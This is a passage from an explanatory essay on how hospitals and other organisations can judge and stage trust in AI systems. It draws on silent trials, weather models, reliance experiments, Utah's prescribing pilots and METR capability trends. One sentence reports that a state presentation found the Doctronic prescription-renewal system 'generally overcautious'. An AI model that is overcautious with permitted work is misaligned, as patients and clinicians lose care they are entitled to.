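abnormal cases. For a sensitivity of around 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 138. If only 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital must collect about 6,900 cases or deliberately add more abnormal ones.

Testing on old records can still overstate a system's performance, because equipment and patients change. *The silent trial* (2022), by Jethro Kwong and colleagues, describes a model they built in Toronto to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 on past cases but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when they ran it silently on new patients. The new cases differed in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC in two further silent trials was between 0.85 and 0.91.

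A hospital would have overestimated the model if it had relied on the original figure, and underestimated what a corrected version could do if it had given up after the first silent trial.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the AI's output, because they never see it. It also delays any benefit, so a hospital that has already seen good results from its own patients needs a reason to keep waiting.

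### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to silent trials because forecasts can be checked within days, there are thousands of cases a week, and a forecast can't change the weather it predicts.

Traditional weather models calculate the future state of the atmosphere from the laws of physics, while AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state tends to follow another. In 2021 Martin Schultz and colleagues wrote that AI might one day make the physical models obsolete, but only after several fundamental breakthroughs. No AI model could match the physical ones at the time, so this was not capability denial.

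Two years later, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures. Each measure combined a variable such as temperature, an altitude and a number of days ahead. ECMWF kept using its physical model while it tested the alternatives. In 2023 it began running several companies' AI models on live data and publishing their forecasts as experimental products. That October it added an early version of its own AI model, the AIFS.

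The AIFS became operational in February 2025, after about 16 months of live comparison. ECMWF reported that it beat the physical model by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. In July, ECMWF added a version that produces many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is.

ECMWF kept the physical model running. That model used a grid of about 9 km, roughly three times finer than that of the AIFS, and forecast some quantities that the AIFS did not. The AIFS also depended on the physical model for the description of current weather from which it started its forecasts.

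In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced an AI weather model that needed less than 1% of the computing power of its physical model. The AI model forecast cyclone tracks more accurately but cyclone strength less accurately. NOAA also introduced a system that combines AI and physical forecasts, which generally performed better than either component alone.

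The weakness on storm strength comes partly from how developers score forecasts in training. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal probability, and raise the wind there by 40 km/h. A forecast that names one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 40 km/h in both towns, and the squared errors add up to 3,200, so the average is 1,600. A forecast of an extra 20 km/h in each town always scores 800. This lower score is better, although the forecast never predicts the dangerous wind that will certainly hit one of the towns. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore rewards forecasts that spread the wind across possible locations and understate its peak.

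AI models were also weak on record-breaking weather, another kind of unfamiliar case. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physical model still beat leading AI models, including GraphCast, on record heat, cold and wind. The further a temperature exceeded the old record, the more the AI models tended to underestimate it.

The weakness in forecasting strong storms came from particular models and training methods, and other AI models can forecast such storms. For the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind ran a model that it had also trained on records of past cyclones. In preliminary scores, the model's five-day track errors were less than half those of NOAA's main physical model, and it also forecast storm strength well.

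### Dividing the cases

The weather results suggest using each model where it has the better record. Hospitals can likewise send each case to the person or machine likely to handle it better. For example, if software is sure of its answer in 600 cases out of 1,000, a hospital could give it those cases, provided it is likely to do better on them than clinicians, and send the other 400 to clinicians.

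| | Cases | Software correct | Doctor correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software is sure | 600 | 99% | 95% |
| Software is unsure | 400 | 80% | 90% |

The software alone gets 914 cases right and the doctor alone gets 930. If the software handles the cases where its confidence score is high and the doctor handles the rest, together they get 954 right.

Giving the doctor the software's advice on every case could in theory do better still, since the doctor would have two sources of evidence. But doctors often combine the two badly, as the radiology experiment with CheXpert showed. If advice moves the doctor's accuracy halfway towards the software's in both groups, the total is 922, which is worse than the doctor working alone.

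Time matters as well as accuracy. If an error costs c, the doctor's time costs t, and the software and doctor are right with probabilities a and h, the software should take the case when

c(1 − a) < c(1 − h) + t

With an error cost of 200 and a time cost of 10, the software can be up to 5 percentage points less accurate than the doctor and still be the better choice.

In 2022, Christian Leibig and colleagues, working with Vara, tested this approach on past mammograms. Their software was less accurate than the average radiologist. They then simulated a system in which the software decided cases when its confidence was high and left the others to radiologists. The system's sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than that of radiologists working alone, and its specificity was 1.0 point higher. The software handled 63% of the examinations.

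Evidence from real screening concerns a milder version, in which radiologists still made every decision. A German study published in 2025 covered 463,094 women. The software marked clearly normal mammograms and warned radiologists when they called a mammogram normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. They chose when to use the software, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups.

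Dividing cases between the software and doctors can correct both overestimation and underestimation, because doctors handle the cases where the software is weak and don't get the chance to overrule it where it is strong. The sorting fails if the software is confidently wrong, since no doctor sees the case. The hospital therefore needs random checks like those Nash and colleagues proposed for X-rays.

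### Confidence, explanations and answering first

Where the law or the nature of the task requires a person to decide every case, designers can change how the AI's advice appears. They should measure how each change affects over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the program is right on 60. A doctor who defers to the program 80% of the time, regardless of who is right, accepts 32 wrong answers and rejects 12 right ones. After a warning about AI, the doctor defers only half the time, accepting 20 wrong answers and rejecting 30 right ones. Over-reliance has fallen by more than a third, but total errors have risen from 44 to 50. To reduce both kinds of error, the doctor must get better at telling the program's right answers from its wrong ones.

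Explanations often don help people tell when an AI is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make an answer much easier to check, for example by marking the route through a difficult maze. Highlighting the relevant sentence in a patient's notes can do this for a claimed allergy, but a paragraph of plausible reasoning usually can't.

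In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, displaying the AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was more confident, but did not make their decisions more accurate overall. The researchers suggested that people also need information the AI lacks. Without it, a doctor who learns that the AI is unsure has no better basis for a decision.

Another method is to make people answer before they see the AI's advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore suits a tool that is wrong fairly often, but may do harm with a very accurate one.

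Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Methods that force people to think before accepting advice tended to help, as did second opinions. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, and neither did explanations based on similar examples or on the features that influenced the AI. But 13 of the experiments reported how often people relied on the AI too much, and only eight reported how often they relied on it too little, though some used other measures of similar mistakes. A method that only makes people more suspicious of the AI could therefore look better in this research than it is.

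Of the 22 experiments, 20 had lay participants and seven used a simulated AI, so a hospital should treat the findings as designs worth trying on its own staff.

### Quiz teams with AI members

Skilled people who want to win may use advice better than paid volunteers do. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. Each team chose two systems per round without being told how good the systems were. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw each system's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer.

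| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's AI systems, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer, if someone could always pick it | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The players' final answers beat even a perfect choice between the two AI systems. Players with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct one from the AI 3.9% of the time (under-reliance), and players with a correct answer gave it up for a wrong one 1.7% of the time (over-reliance). The paper also reports that players adopted correct AI answers 94.4% of the time, which seems to imply 5.6% under-reliance, so the exact rate depends on the counting method.

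These rates are far lower than those in the medical experiments, probably in large part because the tasks differ. In about half the cases, the players had no answer or were unsure of theirs, and they then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. People usually know when they can't name a composer, but a doctor reading an X-ray always has an impression, which can feel right even when it is wrong.

The averages also hide cases in which players judged the systems' answers very badly. When one system repeated the players' wrong answer and the other was right, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%. Players treated agreement as evidence that an answer was correct, which is sensible only if the systems don't make the same mistakes.

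The confidence scores were nearly useless for settling disagreements. Decisions that relied on them were right 52.3% of the time. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Each developer had produced its scores differently, so they were not comparable. A hospital could use the results of its silent trial to correct a product's scores. If the product's "90% sure" answers were right 70% of the time on local cases, the screen should show 70%.

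Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players were also drawn to explanations that quoted the question or repeated its words, while coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right.

On another type of question, the AI systems could answer without asking anyone, and the players could only mute them. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases, after the system had lost them points. In 18% of cases they muted too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a round of 20. One team asked to mute a system after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. A single absurd answer is weak evidence about the next one, and a running score would have been a better basis for the decision.

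Gor and colleagues did not vary the aids at random, so they can't show that better explanations caused better choices. The question writers also targeted known weaknesses of AI, and the systems used older models such as GPT-4.1.

### What training changes

Institutions propose training more often than any other remedy. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the West Point results as evidence that training works, but the study did not train anyone. Cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice but no less averse to algorithms. If training was responsible for the difference, it reduced overtrust without reducing aversion.

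According to Defense One, 87.7% of the cadets saw strong beneficial uses for AI, compared with 72.5% of the public. The cadets were also more likely to look at a tool's own indicators of confidence. That helps only to the extent that the indicators are reliable, and it would have done little for the quiz players.

Training has had modest results in experiments. In Skitka's flight simulator, it helped students resist wrong instructions but did not help them spot unannounced events. Twenty hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from flawed advice.

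Practice with quick feedback looks more promising. Over a tournament of about two hours, the quiz teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18%. When the two systems disagreed, the players' success in picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. They also adopted more of the correct answers available, so they seem to have both overestimated and underestimated the AI less. There was no comparison group, and the topics changed between rounds, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

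A hospital could imitate this by having staff work through 50 past cases with the software and see the true diagnosis after each one. The cases should include the software's typical errors as well as its surprising successes. If they include only errors, staff may just learn to reject the software's advice. The hospital would need to measure how often staff trust the software too much and how often they trust it too little, both before and after the training and again some months later.

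### Utah's prescribing pilots

An organisation can also give a system more authority in steps, as it collects evidence. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI looks at face scans and a questionnaire, and can choose only from approved topical treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

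| Stage | Patients | Check by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No stated limit | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The AI advances to the next stage only if it reaches 95% agreement with doctors, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a slightly different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. It also reports the company's claim that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations.

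Staged authority guards against hype because the system starts with no power to act alone, and against denial because a system that performs well can gain authority regardless of anyone's general opinion of AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that its 12-month permission is not an endorsement of the product, and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

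An earlier Utah pilot shows that the steps do not have to be automatic. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The state's medical board worried that the system would authorise refills independently, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). About three months after the launch, a clinician was still authorising every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents by then, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that an attacker might exploit.

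Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure of safety. A doctor who reads the AI's finished prescription may approve it out of habit, so it would be better for some reviewers to write their own prescription before seeing the AI's. Doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the Doctronic system as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system was generally overcautious.

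### What 100 patients can show

If a serious error has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no serious errors occur in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n.

| Cases without a serious error | Error rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
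| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even if the first stage of the acne pilot produced no serious errors, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about one patient in 33. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the pilot would have a 90% chance of showing no such error among 100 patients and a 61% chance among 500. The early stages can detect a system that causes serious harm often, but not one that does so occasionally.

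The 95% agreement rule is also imprecise at this sample size. If it allows up to five disagreements in the first 100 prescriptions, a system with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would fail about 21% of the time.

For acne creams this may be good enough, because most mistakes are mild and a doctor can correct them a week later. Utah set larger review stages for a more sensitive task, the renewal of some psychiatric prescriptions in a pilot by the company Legion. Clinicians check each of the first 250 requests before the AI's decision takes effect, and they must agree with the AI in more than 98% of cases. They review the next 1,000 after the decisions take effect, with a threshold of 99%, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

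Random sampling in the last stage can also miss serious errors. Suppose the acne system writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and one in 500 contains a serious error. That is about four errors a month, and a 10% sample would have only about a one in three chance of including any of them. Having doctors also review every reported side effect matters more here than the random sample, provided patients report them.

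### When evidence expires

A careful trial measures one version of a system at one time. METR tracks how fast AI models change by measuring their time horizons, mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task on which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

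At that rate, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t / 3.6)

That is a factor of about 3.2 after six months and 10 after a year. A hospital that tests a general-purpose model for a software task in January and signs a contract in December may be judging the latest model by a result that is out of date by a factor of ten. If it then bases a three-year policy on that result, it will underestimate what the models can do for most of that time.

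The doubling time doesn't show how reliable a model is on the hospital's own tasks. A model that succeeds half the time is useless for many jobs, and METR does not publish a horizon for 99% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that broken tasks would distort the result. If one task in 100 has a faulty answer key, even a perfect model scores 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% do. It also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

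An update can also make a system worse at a task it once passed. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether the same set of numbers were prime. The March 2023 version got 84% right and the June version 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this did not show a loss of ability, since neither version really tested the numbers. The older one mostly guessed "prime" and the newer one mostly guessed "not prime". That was a good point about capability, but a business with a product built on the March version would still have had a problem in June.

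An organisation can deal with both kinds of change by attaching a version and an expiry date to every test result. It can keep a private set of local cases and rerun them when the supplier updates the system, when its own equipment or patients change, and after a fixed period even if nothing has changed. A few months is a reasonable period for a general-purpose model. Results for software that stays the same can remain valid for longer, as long as routine checks show no drift.

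The total score is not enough when comparing two versions of a system. If the old version got 950 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 970, the update may have fixed 35 errors and introduced 15 new ones. Someone should look at those 15 before the new version goes live, because staff have learned to trust the system on cases like them.

Rejections should also have an expiry date, because organisations rarely notice when a product they turned down gets better. Rerunning the saved cases on a rejected product once or twice a year takes little work, and it is one of the few routine checks that can uncover capability denial.
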